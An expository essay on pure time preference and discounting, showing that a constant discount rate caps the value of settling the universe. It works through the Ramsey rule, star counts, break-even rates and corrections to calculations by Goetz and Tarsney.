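# Pure time preference and bounded demand for the far future

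## Pure time preference and the scale of the far future

Pure time preference means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. Economists build it into models of saving and climate policy, and philosophers argue about whether a moral view may include it. It changes little over a few years, but it can outweigh every other consideration over the time in which people might settle other stars. This is because a weight that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year becomes tiny long before any ship could cross the galaxy.

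Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, made two remarks about discounting the future that are in tension. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote a passage he wrote in the 1920s, published posthumously in 1931. Ramsey wrote that in time the world will cool and everything will die, but that this is a long way off and "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing". He was describing how he pictured the world in perspective, with people large in the foreground and the stars as small as coins, and he saw time the same way. But in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which asks how much of its income a nation should save, Ramsey (1928) assumed that the nation should not discount later enjoyments. He wrote that such discounting is "ethically indefensible" and comes merely from "the weakness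 of the imagination".

Beard and Kaczmarek suspect that the 1928 verdict repeats the orthodoxy of the economist Arthur Pigou more than Ramsey's own conviction. Whatever Ramsey privately thought, the two remarks can both be true, because one is arithmetic that holds for anyone who discounts at a compound rate, and the other is about whether anyone should discount.

### Weights, rates and sums

The discount function, D(t), is the weight that a person or a moral view gives today to a unit of wellbeing t years from now. Wellbeing today has weight 1. The rate of pure time preference, δ, is the percentage by which the weight falls per year of delay. If δ is constant, the discounting is exponential and D(t) = e^(-δt). The weight then halves about every 0.693/δ years, which is 69 years at a rate of 1 per cent and 693 years at 0.1 per cent.

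| Rate δ | Half-life | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 69 years | 0.37 | 0.000045 |
| 2% | 35 years | 0.14 | 0.000000002 |

In his illustration, Ramsey used a rate of about three-quarters of one per cent, at which utility now is worth twice as much as utility a century later and four times as much as utility two centuries later. He also gave a reason for holding the rate constant. Suppose that people in 1928 applied a higher rate to the next fifty years and a lower one after that. They would compare 2000 with 2050 at the lower rate, while people in 2000 with the same preferences would use the higher one, so the two generations would disagree about how to weigh the same years.

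Utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of the wellbeing in them. Discounted utilitarianism ranks them by the sum of D(t) × W(t) over all years, where W(t) is the total wellbeing in year t and D(t) is the weight given to that year. With δ at zero, this is ordinary utilitarianism. With δ at 1 per cent, about 22,000 people living a thousand years from now count for as much as one equally happy person living today.

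### The Ramsey rule

Most of the discount rates in public debate apply to money or goods, and these are usually higher than anyone's δ. The formula that connects the two is the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate on future consumption, g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the benefit of an extra pound falls as people grow richer. If η is 1.5, a 1 per cent rise in someone's consumption reduces the benefit they would get from an extra pound by about 1.5 per cent.

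Beard and Kaczmarek point out that the rule does not appear in this form in the 1928 paper, but it follows from one of Ramsey's equations. A saver can give up a pound today and get it back in a year with interest at rate r. On the best possible plan this swap brings no gain, or the saver would already have made it. So the good done by an extra pound must fall at the rate r − δ, which is just enough to cancel the interest after allowing for the saver's discount δ on later wellbeing. Growth makes it fall at the rate ηg. Setting these two rates equal gives the rule, r = δ + ηg.

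If growth is 2 per cent, η is 1.5 and δ is 1 per cent, then r is 4 per cent, and a pound's worth of consumption in a hundred years is worth less than two pence today. If δ is zero, r is still 3 per cent and the same pound is worth five pence, so most of the discounting in this example comes from growth. Only δ discounts wellbeing, so a unit of wellbeing in a hundred years keeps 37 per cent of its weight when δ is 1 per cent and all of it when δ is zero.

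### Four things that resemble it

Several other reasons for caring less about later benefits produce similar numbers, and an example distinguishes them. Two drums of solvent lie buried under a town. One will leak today and make 1,000 people ill for a month. The other will leak in sixty years and cause the same month-long illness in another 1,000 people, 500 of whom are now small children and 500 of whom are not yet born. Someone with a 1 per cent annual rate of pure time preference counts the later leak as equivalent to 549 illnesses today.

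People sixty years from now will probably be richer, which the ηg term in Ramsey's rule accounts for. But a month of illness is about as bad for a rich person as for a poor one, so their wealth is no reason to count the later leak as less than 1,000. Wealth does matter if the leak costs its victims money. With the numbers above, losing £100 in sixty years is as bad as losing about £17 now. If the town were going to get poorer, the same reasoning would give the later loss more weight than the earlier one, whereas pure time preference would still give it less. Saving behaviour alone may not show whether people are discounting for wealth or for time, since Ramsey noticed that his mathematics could translate a discount on the future into a discount on high incomes.

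Humanity may also be extinct before the later leak can make anyone ill. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change assumed a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and Beard and Kaczmarek note that this was the only component of Stern's δ. At that rate, a person would be more likely to die in an extinction than in a car crash. Over sixty years, it reduces the later leak to about 942 expected illnesses. Economists often include this risk in δ, and Beard and Kaczmarek defend doing so, but it is a probability and would be zero if humanity's survival were certain. Strictly, then, Stern's rate of pure time preference is zero. The discount also covers only the extinction risk that a decision doesn't change. Someone deciding whether to make extinction less likely has to count everything that extinction would destroy.

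Some people hold that only those who already exist matter morally. On this view the later leak counts as 500, because the unborn victims don't count and the children count fully. This often agrees with pure time preference in practice, since almost everyone now alive will be dead in a century. But pure time preference reduces moral weight gradually over time, while this view gives full weight to everyone who already exists and none to anyone else. If someone now alive survived for a million years, the end of their life would count as much as the beginning.

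Tying up money also has a cost. If repairing the second drum costs £1 million and the work can wait, the town can put about £91,000 aside today at 4 per cent interest and pay for the repair when it is due. This makes the later repair cheap without making the later illness matter any less, and it doesn't apply if the drum has to be repaired now or never. Ramsey noted that a person who can borrow and lend at 4 per cent must be equally pleased with £1 now and £1.04 next year, whatever that person thinks about later wellbeing. The market rate does not reveal δ either. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, long-term interest rates reflect the marginal saver, who is indifferent between saving and borrowing at the going rate and whose choices mix impatience with expectations of growth.

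Suppose instead that all 1,000 later victims are children already alive, the town is certain to survive, and the council must repair one drum today and will never get another chance. The later leak then counts as 1,000 illnesses under each of the four other reasons, but still as 549 under pure time preference at 1 per cent.

### How much there is to discount

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many lives are forgone by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would forgo roughly 10¹⁴ human lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be nearer 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should worry less about how soon settlement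 happens than about whether it happens at all. His argument assumes no time discounting. That assumption matters a great deal because the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, is about 50 million light years away, so settlers would need at least 50 million years to reach it.

The supercluster is a tiny part of what a civilisation could reach in principle. The expansion of space is accelerating, so a signal sent today towards a sufficiently distant galaxy will never arrive. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) defines the "affectable universe" as everything that a signal sent now could still reach. Ord calculates that it is a sphere around the Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. It has at least a hundred million times as many stars as Bostrom's supercluster, but contains less than 5 per cent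 of the galaxies that astronomers can see.

Other estimates of this boundary agree fairly well. Astronomers describe it by redshift, the amount by which expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives a limit of about 1.8, the same as Ord's. The older *A Map of the Universe* gives 1.69 and estimates that our radio signals will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars in total.

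Ships travel more slowly than signals, so they can reach less matter. A ship that maintains half the speed of light covers half the radius that a signal does, and so an eighth of the volume. At a tenth of light speed, it can reach only a thousandth of the matter. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) analyse a scheme in which machines dismantle Mercury to build solar collectors around the sun, which then power the launch of small self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. They estimate that 116 million galaxies are in range for probes launched at 50 per cent of light speed, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent.

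Ord's rule would give about 2.5 billion reachable galaxies at half the speed of light, some twenty times Armstrong and Sandberg's figure. Much of the gap arises because their probes coast all the way and lose speed as space expands, while Ord's ships stop and accelerate again. Ord estimates that coasting can reduce the distance travelled by up to half. Armstrong and Sandberg also counted only bright galaxies. Even their lower figure leaves about a hundred million galaxies within reach.

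### How long it takes

In Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme, the preparations are quick by cosmic standards. Dismantling Mercury takes about 31 years, and even the most energy-intensive set of launches needs only about six hours of the sun's output. These figures assume automation far beyond anything that exists, and Armstrong and Sandberg present the scheme to show what physics allows, not to predict what will happen.

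*Eternity in six hours* cites a range of 50 million to one billion years for settling the disc of the Milky Way with ships well below light speed. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) gives a wider range for exploring the galaxy, from about a million years with a large fleet at a tenth of light speed to 100 billion years with a single wandering ship. Beyond the galaxy, on Ord's figures, travellers at or near light speed would arrive at half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years, 90 per cent within 60 billion and 99 per cent within 100 billion. Some stars would still be burning then, since the smallest last for trillions of years.

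Resources may do the most good some time after a civilisation reaches them. Erasing a bit of information takes energy in proportion to the surrounding temperature, and the universe is cooling. A civilisation that wanted to run as much computation as possible might therefore store its energy for as long as 1.4 trillion years, until the cooling stops. Ord treats this as an upper bound, because hardware may not work at such temperatures, and other physicists have disputed the benefit of waiting. If waiting does help, most of what a settled universe could produce would come later than the arrival dates suggest.

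A patient civilisation therefore has little reason to hurry to set out. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach for ever, or one part in five billion of the total. Waiting a million years loses 0.02 per cent, and waiting a billion loses about 20 per cent. Ord concludes that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by even one part in five billion. For somebody with a rate of pure time preference of 1 per cent a year, the same delay would take 1 per cent off the weight of the whole enterprise, a loss fifty million times as great.

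All of these distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Evidence against that assumption has been building. Berkeley Lab's *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve* (2025) reports some from the largest three-dimensional map of the universe made by then. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of a second large galaxy survey also do not quite fit the standard theory. If dark energy changes only modestly, Ord expects roughly the same limits. If it weakens enough for the acceleration to stop, the cap on the number of reachable galaxies disappears, although decaying matter and rival civilisations might still keep the usable amount finite. If it strengthens, expansion could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy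 could be fading*, mentions the remote possibility that expansion reverses and the universe collapses.

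## Why a constant discount rate caps the value of cosmic expansion

No ship can outrun light, which limits how fast a civilisation can acquire stars. If settlers leave the sun in all directions at a steady fraction v of the speed of light, then after t years they occupy a ball with a radius of v × t light-years. The volume of a ball grows with the cube of its radius, so they hold eight times as many stars after 2,000 years as after 1,000. Real settlers would gain stars more slowly, because the galaxy is a thin disc and the expansion of space carries distant galaxies away. The cube of time is therefore a generous estimate of how resources can grow.

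At any constant positive rate of pure time preference, the weight on later years eventually falls faster than any cubic function of time grows. An endless expansion therefore has a finite discounted value, nearly all of which arrives early.

### Doublings and halvings

Settlers must increase the radius of their territory by 26 per cent to double the number of stars they hold. This takes another 26 years after 100 years of travel, 260 years after 1,000, and 260,000 years after a million. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent, the weight of a unit of wellbeing halves every 69 years, so it halves about 3,750 times while settlers who have travelled for a million years double their stars once.

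The table follows an expansion at that rate and counts the stars held after a century as one.

| Year | Stars held | Weight | Stars × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 27 | 0.050 | 1.34 |
| 500 | 125 | 0.0067 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.000045 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.000016 |

The yearly value peaks in year 300, or 3/δ, and then declines. A declining stream can still add up to infinity if it declines slowly enough, so the proof must also show that this one declines fast enough. After about year 480, the number of stars grows by less than 50 per cent in any 69-year period, while the weight halves. Each period therefore yields less than three-quarters as much as the one before. The sum of all these periods can't exceed four times the first, because 1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + … adds up to 4. So everything that settlers do after year 480 is worth at most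 four times what they do in the first 69 of those years.

The same argument works for any power of time and any constant positive discount rate. If the number of stars grew with the tenth power of time, the steady shrinking would begin around year 1,670 instead of year 480.

### What the whole expansion is worth

A bank that pays 1 per cent interest can pay a customer £1 a year for ever on a deposit of £100. In the same way, one unit of value a year for ever, discounted at a rate of δ a year, is worth 1/δ units today, or 100 units at 1 per cent.

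Let n be the number of stars per cubic light-year. In year t the edge of the settled region is a sphere with an area of 4π(vt)², and it moves outwards by v light-years, so settlers reach 4πnv³t² new stars that year. Adding these up requires the discounted sum of t² over all years. A yearly payment that rises by £1 each year is equivalent to starting a new perpetual payment of £1 a year every year. Each perpetual payment is worth £1/δ when it starts, so starting one every year for ever is worth £1/δ². Since t² rises by about 2t each year, a yearly payment of £t² is equivalent to starting about 2t of these perpetual payments in year t, which is worth 2 × 1/δ² × 1/δ, or £2/δ³. The approximation becomes exact as the time steps get shorter.

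If settlers use up each star on arrival and get one unit of value from it, the total is therefore:

8πnv³/δ³

If each star instead yields one unit a year for ever, it is worth 1/δ units on the day that settlers reach it, and the total is:

8πnv³/δ⁴

*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) gives a density of about 0.14 stars per cubic parsec near the sun, or about 0.004 per cubic light-year. If this density holds everywhere, the stars last for ever and settlers leave today at the speed of light, then at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year their endless expansion is worth as much as 100,000 stars in full use from today. At half the speed of light it is worth about 13,000 such stars, and at a tenth about 100. These numbers are large compared with one sun, but the affectable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars.

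Speed and density affect the total value but not when it arrives. If the stars last, the share of the discounted value still to come after year t is e^(-x)(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x is δ × t. This share falls to 1 per cent when x is about 10. The 99 per cent horizon, the date by which 99 per cent of the discounted value of an endless future has arrived, is therefore about 10/δ years after departure, or 1,000 years at a rate of 1 per cent and 10,000 years at 0.1 per cent. If settlers use up each star on arrival, the horizon is about 8.4/δ years, or 840 and 8,400 years at the same rates.

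Even at the speed of light, settlers would reach only about 17 million stars in 1,000 years. Those are at most one in about sixty trillion of the reachable stars, yet a person who discounts at 1 per cent a year and gets only those stars loses less than 1 per cent of the value of the whole expansion.

A benefit a million years away has a weight of about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ at a discount rate of 1 per cent and about 10⁻⁴³⁴ at 0.1 per cent. Multiplying the larger weight by the number of stars in the affectable universe gives less than 10⁻⁴¹⁰.

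### Break-even rates

How patient must somebody be to care about a distant prize? Suppose that R stars become available after T years. They are worth one star today when R × e^(-δT) = 1, which happens at a rate of:

δ = ln(R)/T

Here ln R is the natural logarithm of R, the power to which one must raise e to get R. A person with a higher discount rate prefers the single star now.

| Prize | Stars (R) | Delay in years (T) | Break-even rate per year |
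|---|---|---|---|
| The galaxy | 10¹¹ | 10⁵ | 0.025% |
| The Virgo Supercluster | 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁷ | 0.00006% (6 × 10⁻⁷) |
| Half of the affectable universe | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.00000017% (1.7 × 10⁻⁹) |

The break-even rate falls as the prize grows, because larger prizes are further away and distance matters much more than size. Doubling T halves the rate, but doubling R barely changes it. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts humanity's energy use at 633 exajoules a year and the sun's output at about 12 × 10¹⁵, some 19 trillion times as much. Comparing the galaxy with today's energy supply instead of a fully used star multiplies R by that factor, but raises the break-even rate only from 0.025 to 0.056 per cent. The delay of 100,000 years is the shortest possible, since light takes about that long to cross the galaxy. With the 50 million years that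 Armstrong and Sandberg cite as the low end for slower ships, the rate is 0.00005 per cent.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney found a threshold of the same kind while studying a different problem. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2019) compares spending a million dollars on people alive now with spending it to make humanity's long-run survival slightly more likely. Later events, such as another catastrophe, may cancel the effect of the survival money. If these events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that the effect still exists after t years is e^(-rt), which multiplies the growing number of settled stars exactly as a discount function would. The later journal version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, assumes that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that the money raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. On these assumptions, the survival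 money does more good only if r is below about 0.0135 per cent a year.

Those assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the far future, and r is a probability that does not measure anyone's patience. But a rate of pure time preference would add to r in the formula, and it would also discount all the value in the model for the thousand years that pass before the model begins. On these assumptions, somebody who discounts at even 0.02 per cent should spend the money on people alive now.

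### Goetz's galaxy

Phil Goetz made a similar calculation in *Rationalists don't care about the future* (2011), posted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. He treated the galaxy as a flat disc with a radius of 50,000 light-years and 100 billion stars, which thin out steadily from the centre to the edge. Settlers start at the centre, travel at the speed of light, and keep getting value from every star they reach. Because the area they have settled grows with the square of time, they hold about 120t² stars after t years, minus a small correction that Goetz dropped. All of these choices raise the calculated value of the future.

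Goetz based the discount rate on investment returns, which roughly double money every ten years, so the weight of a benefit halves every ten years, a rate of about 6.9 per cent. Market returns are poor evidence of pure time preference, as the Ramsey rule shows, but the calculation works for any rate.

The first ten years hold only 3.3 per cent of the value, not 96.7 per cent as Goetz concluded. Half of the value arrives within 39 years and 99 per cent within about 120. The formula Goetz used gives the value still to come after year t, which is 6,006 in year 0 (the total) and 5,805 in year 10. Goetz read 5,805 as the amount that had already arrived. Both figures also lack a factor of 120, which doesn't affect the shares.

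A commenter who evaluated the integral with several programs pointed this out, but Goetz rejected the correction. Goetz argued that if the weight halves every ten years, half of the total should come from the first ten. That would be true if the settlers held the same number of stars throughout, but in Goetz's model they hold a hundred times as many in year 100 as in year 10. The first decade therefore has very few stars, even though its weights are the highest.

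The general conclusion still holds after the correction, since nothing after the first century or so matters much at this rate. But the correction weakens Goetz's inference that "we need not even consider expansion beyond our planet", because nearly all of the value in the corrected figures comes from expansion after the first decade. At the density of stars near the sun, 0.004 per cubic light-year, an expansion that started today at the speed of light would be worth about 300 suns even at a discount rate of 6.9 per cent. Goetz's advice is still right if the settlers can't leave soon, since launching a century from now would divide that value by about a thousand, to a third of a sun.

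### Trying to escape the cap

The argument assumes that the rate of pure time preference is constant and positive, that resources grow no faster than some power of time, and that the value anyone can get from a unit of resources in a year has an upper limit. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject at least one of these assumptions.

If the rate falls towards zero as benefits become more distant, the sum can be infinite, and a later section covers such discount functions. Lowering a constant rate doesn't remove the cap, but it can make the cap irrelevant. Tarsney's extreme example is proton decay, which many physicists suspect occurs with a half-life of at least 10³⁰ years. A civilisation's matter would then disappear at a constant rate of at most about 7 × 10⁻³¹ a year (Tarsney prints 7 × 10⁻²⁹, which is right only as a percentage). Even this rate eventually outweighs any polynomial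 growth, but the horizon is then more than 10³¹ years away, long after the last stars have burned out. For bounded demand, the horizon must fall before the civilisation reaches most of the stars accessible to it.

#### Faster growth in resources

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when exponential growth in energy use must stop. If energy use grows at a constant rate and comes from starlight, the volume of the settled region has to grow at that rate and its radius at a third of it, so the edge must move faster as the region gets larger. At 2.14 per cent a year, the average growth of world energy use between 1964 and 2024, the edge reaches the speed of light when the radius is about 140 light-years. By their formula, with sun-like stars at the local density, this happens about 1,900 years from now. At 15 per cent, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, it happens after about 240 years,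 at a radius of 20 light-years. *Population Growth, Energy Use* calls the same barrier the "light cage". Once the edge reaches the speed of light, the number of stars in the region can grow no faster than the cube of time.

Before growth reaches the barrier, its rate of 2.14 per cent exceeds the 1 per cent discount rate, so the early years hold less of the value than the cubic formula implies. This postpones the 99 per cent horizon by at most the length of the growth phase. In this example, the horizon is about 2,800 years away instead of 1,000.

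Only growth that never stops can remove the horizon. Goetz credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, with the point that a loophole in physics might allow exponential expansion "whether through space, additional universes, or downward in size". If it allowed growth at or above δ forever, the discounted total would be infinite. Bostrom (2011) makes the general point in *Infinite Ethics* that for any discount factor, one can describe a world whose value grows faster than the factor shrinks it. Bostrom argues that to exclude every such world, the rate would have to become infinite at some distance, so that nothing beyond it would matter.

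Calling the loophole unlikely doesn't help much, because any positive probability of endless growth above δ makes the expectation infinite for a person who maximises expected discounted value. The cap holds under known physics, but it doesn't limit the value such a person expects unless they ignore very small probabilities. One reply to Goetz asked how sure anybody could be that the speed of light is a real limit, and noted that someone who is 99 per cent sure should still care about the remaining 1 per cent. Another commenter didn't find such possibilities unboundedly motivating, and thought discounting was a bad way to represent a limited concern for vast numbers of people.

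Yet the loophole gives an impatient person little reason to want distant stars. Suppose each settled star can seed new universes, whose number then grows exponentially at a rate g. A star settled today will always have e^(gT) times as many descendants as one settled T years later. At a growth rate of 2 per cent, a head start of a thousand years multiplies the number of descendants by nearly 500 million. The impatient person should want resources early and use them to find out whether the loophole exists. Galaxies reached in a billion years would add almost nothing.

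#### More value from each star

Late stars would matter if the value each star yielded per year kept growing, regardless of when settlers reached it. Goetz also lists this possibility, in which knowledge accumulates for ever and raises the value of each star exponentially. If the value per star grows at a rate g below δ, the formulas above still hold with δ − g in place of δ. With a discount rate of 1 per cent and growth of 0.5 per cent, the horizon moves from 1,000 to 2,000 years. The horizon disappears only if g equals or exceeds δ for ever.

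Holden Karnofsky's essay *This Can't Go On* shows that an economy growing by 2 per cent a year for 8,200 years would become about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large as today's. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of the present world's. Growth at 1 per cent, just enough to cancel a discount rate of 1 per cent, reaches the same point after about 16,000 years. Even if value per star could rise by that whole factor before levelling off, the 99 per cent horizon would come within about 17,000 years, about a sixth of the time light needs to cross the galaxy.

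The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar calculation in *The Age of Em*, quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*. He reckons that a million more years of growth like the last century's would multiply the economy by 10³⁰⁰⁰, which he thinks is physically impossible. The economy would have to double only once a century to grow that much. Even that growth would not offset a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, which divides value by 10⁴³⁴³ over the same period.

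Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected to Hanson's reasoning at Econlib in 2009, arguing that economics is about value, not matter. Once people accept virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, he asked, why couldn't growth of 1 per cent, or even 10, continue for ever in simulations where everyone rules their own utopia? He expected Hanson to answer that computing power would be scarce. Karnofsky concedes on his blog Cold Takes that his argument was never meant as a mathematical proof.

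Caplan is right that a count of atoms alone does not give a ceiling on value. But simulations run on physical hardware, and a finite region with finite energy seems to have only a finite number of distinguishable states. If the value of a region in a given year depends only on what happens there in that year, one of those states is the best, and its value is the ceiling. For value to grow forever, the same physical events would have to become ever more valuable merely because they happen later. Someone could hold that view, but it amounts to a negative rate of pure time preference, which contradicts the premise that the person discounts.

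Growth in market value also need not bring equal growth in wellbeing. Tarsney notes that if η, the Ramsey rule's measure of how fast extra money loses its benefit, is above 1, as economists usually assume, a person's wellbeing has an upper limit however much they consume. If η is 1.5, quadrupling someone's consumption only halves the distance to that limit. If η is exactly 1, exponential growth in consumption raises each person's wellbeing by a fixed amount each year. This adds only one more power of t to the growth in total wellbeing, so the discounted sum remains finite. Wellbeing itself grows exponentially only if η is below 1, at a rate of (1 − η)g. Caplan's endless growth would then outpace discounting only if it exceeded δ/(1 − η), which is 2 per cent a year if η is 0.5 and δ is 1 per cent.

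*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* grants that people have become better at turning resources into value. A modern physics textbook, for example, costs no more to produce than an ancient one and contains far more useful information. Tarsney assumes that such gains will level off within a few centuries, and describes this assumption as unfavourable to the far future. The cap on discounted value requires only that the gains eventually end or continue at a rate below δ.

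### How much discounting astronomical waste allows

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom adds that "some degree of time-discounting" would not change his conclusion, but he doesn't say how much. If the whole supercluster he uses as his example were delivered after 50 million years, it would be worth less than one star today at any discount rate above 0.00006 per cent a year. To keep even half of its undiscounted value, the rate must be below about 0.0000014 per cent. Ramsey's illustrative rate of three-quarters of one per cent is more than 500,000 times that.

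Discounting also weakens Bostrom's preference for safety over speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, he estimates that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. With a constant positive discount rate δ, a delay of d years multiplies the value of everything that follows by e^(-δd). A one-point reduction in risk is then worth a delay of only about 0.01/δ years, which is one year at 1 per cent and ten years at 0.1 per cent. It justifies a delay of 10 million years only if δ is no higher than about 10⁻⁹ a year (one ten-millionth of a per cent).

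On one reading, Bostrom's remark holds at ordinary discount rates. At 1 per cent, an expansion through the sun's neighbourhood that began now at half the speed of light would be worth about 13,000 suns in full use from today, so a discounter with linear values could still consider losing it a disaster. But this depends on leaving soon and travelling fast. If the settlers leave in 500 years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the expansion is worth about two-thirds of one such sun.

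## What impatient values still want

A person who discounts at 1 per cent a year can get almost everything they want from the first thousand years of an expansion, but they may still be hard to please during those years. If their values are linear, a second star today would double what they get this year, and the millionth star would add as much as the first. Pure time preference, which limits what people want across time, can exist without satiation, which limits what they want at any one time, and vice versa.

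### Impatience and satiation

The table shows what share of the best achievable value four kinds of person get from each of three endowments. Patient people have a discount rate of zero, and impatient people discount at 1 per cent. Satiable people get 99 per cent of the best possible year from a single planet. Ships leave today at half the speed of light. A planet counts as a whole star, which exaggerates the planet's worth to people with linear values.

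| Values | One planet | One galaxy | All reachable galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, linear | 10⁻²¹ or less | One part in 20 billion | 100% |
| Patient, satiable | Under 0.1% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Impatient, linear | 0.008% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Impatient, satiable | 99% | Almost 100% | 100% |

Somebody patient with linear values would spend as little as possible on living on a planet and as much as possible on reaching other stars, even if they already had a whole galaxy. MacAskill (2025) points out in *Better Futures*, a series of essays, two of them co-written with Fin Moorhouse, that on linear views even an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible.

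A patient person with satiable values is nearly content with one planet in any given year. But the brightening sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, while the smallest stars burn for trillions. So this person wants to last, and would use a galaxy as a store of fuel, burning it slowly. Other galaxies would be useful mainly as insurance.

An impatient person with linear values gets very little from one planet and would launch ships immediately. Half the discounted value of the expansion arrives within 367 years of departure. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, adds almost nothing, entirely because it is about 2.5 million light-years away. If the Milky Way's 100 billion stars were all available for use today, the impatient person would value them at nearly eight million times the whole expansion. They would also use resources quickly. If a store of fuel does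 the same good whenever they burn it, the best plan is to burn all of it now, because each year of delay loses 1 per cent of the value. Diminishing returns slow this down. If each doubling of the fuel used in a year adds the same amount of value, the best plan is to use 1 per cent of the remaining stock each year, so that half is gone after 69 years.

Only an impatient person with satiable values needs both few resources and little time. One planet for about 460 years gives them 98 per cent of all the value they could ever get.

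Satiable views are not always as modest as the table suggests. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two ways in which a ceiling on value can fail to limit what a view demands. In one, the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations. Humanity then adds only a tiny fraction of the total, and since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough interval, the view is in practice linear in what humanity adds.

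The other problem concerns bad things. Suppose a view adds up goods and bads separately, with diminishing returns to each, and one flourishing solar system provides more than half the maximum value that goods can have. If a civilisation fills 10²² stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to something terrible, it creates a solar system's worth of bads, which cancels more than half of all the good it could achieve. A patient person with this view might be happy to live around one star but still want a say in what happens around all the others. Impatience doesn't have this effect, because a constant discount rate shrinks distant bads by the same factor as distant goods.

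### Speed against scale

A one-year delay inserts another year like the present one and moves everything else back by a year. Let V be the discounted value of everything to come, and w the value of a year like this one. At a rate of δ, the delay loses about δ × V and gains w, so its net cost is roughly:

δV − w

If the future is vastly better than the present, w hardly matters, and a one-year delay at a discount rate of 1 per cent loses about 1 per cent of all value. For someone otherwise sure that humanity will survive, that is as bad as a one-percentage-point risk of extinction. In Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, a utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk by one point. Someone who discounts at 1 per cent would still accept a delay of 12 years to cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent, and 59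 years to cut it from 50 to 10 per cent.

Scale matters far less to impatient people. If the settlers stopped expanding for good in year 840 but kept the stars they already had, an impatient person with linear values would lose 1 per cent of the value of the expansion. A one-year delay at the start would lose the same amount. Whether ships take 50 million years or a billion to fill the galaxy makes no difference.

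Impatient people with linear values still care a great deal about the speed of the first ships, because halving it divides the value of the expansion by eight. Those with satiable values can ignore the ships, but they still lose if a cure for dementia arrives ten years late.

Impatience gives a reason to hurry only if the discounted future is worth more than an endless repetition of the present. If wellbeing stays at today's level for ever, then at a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, V equals 100 years of wellbeing at that level, δV equals w, and a delay loses no value.

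Patient people have to ask how a change affects the whole future. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of how well things are going at each moment, so the value of changing the future is the area between the old curve and the new one. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) applies this to a burst of progress that moves everything forward by a year. If humanity's end has a fixed date, as it would if the sun's death caused it, people skip a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality. If progress itself brings on the end, for example through a fatal invention, the end also comes a year sooner, so people skip a year at today's quality and gain nothing in its place.

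Suppose that life continues at today's standard for 50 years and then becomes ten times as good for another 950, after which humanity dies out. Moving everything forward by a year has these effects, measured in years of present-day wellbeing:

| | The end stays where it was | The end also comes a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Patient (δ = 0) | Gains 9 | Loses 1 |
| Impatient (δ = 1%) | Gains 5.5 | Gains 5.5 |

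The cause of humanity's end therefore determines whether patient people should want faster progress, but has almost no bearing on whether impatient people should. Forethought finds this troubling because, if progress brings the end nearer, the impatient case for it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". That fairly describes the right-hand column, though an impatient person could reply that the people who lose out are so far in the future that they count for almost nothing. Anyone shocked by this reply objects to discounting itself.

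Whether faster science is worth its risks also depends on how much the future is worth. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, weighs the gains in health and income from faster science against the danger that it will let terrorists engineer deadlier viruses sooner. The risk estimates come from a forecasting tournament, in which specialists gave annual extinction risks about 140 times as high as those of superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. With the specialists' figures, faster science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare.

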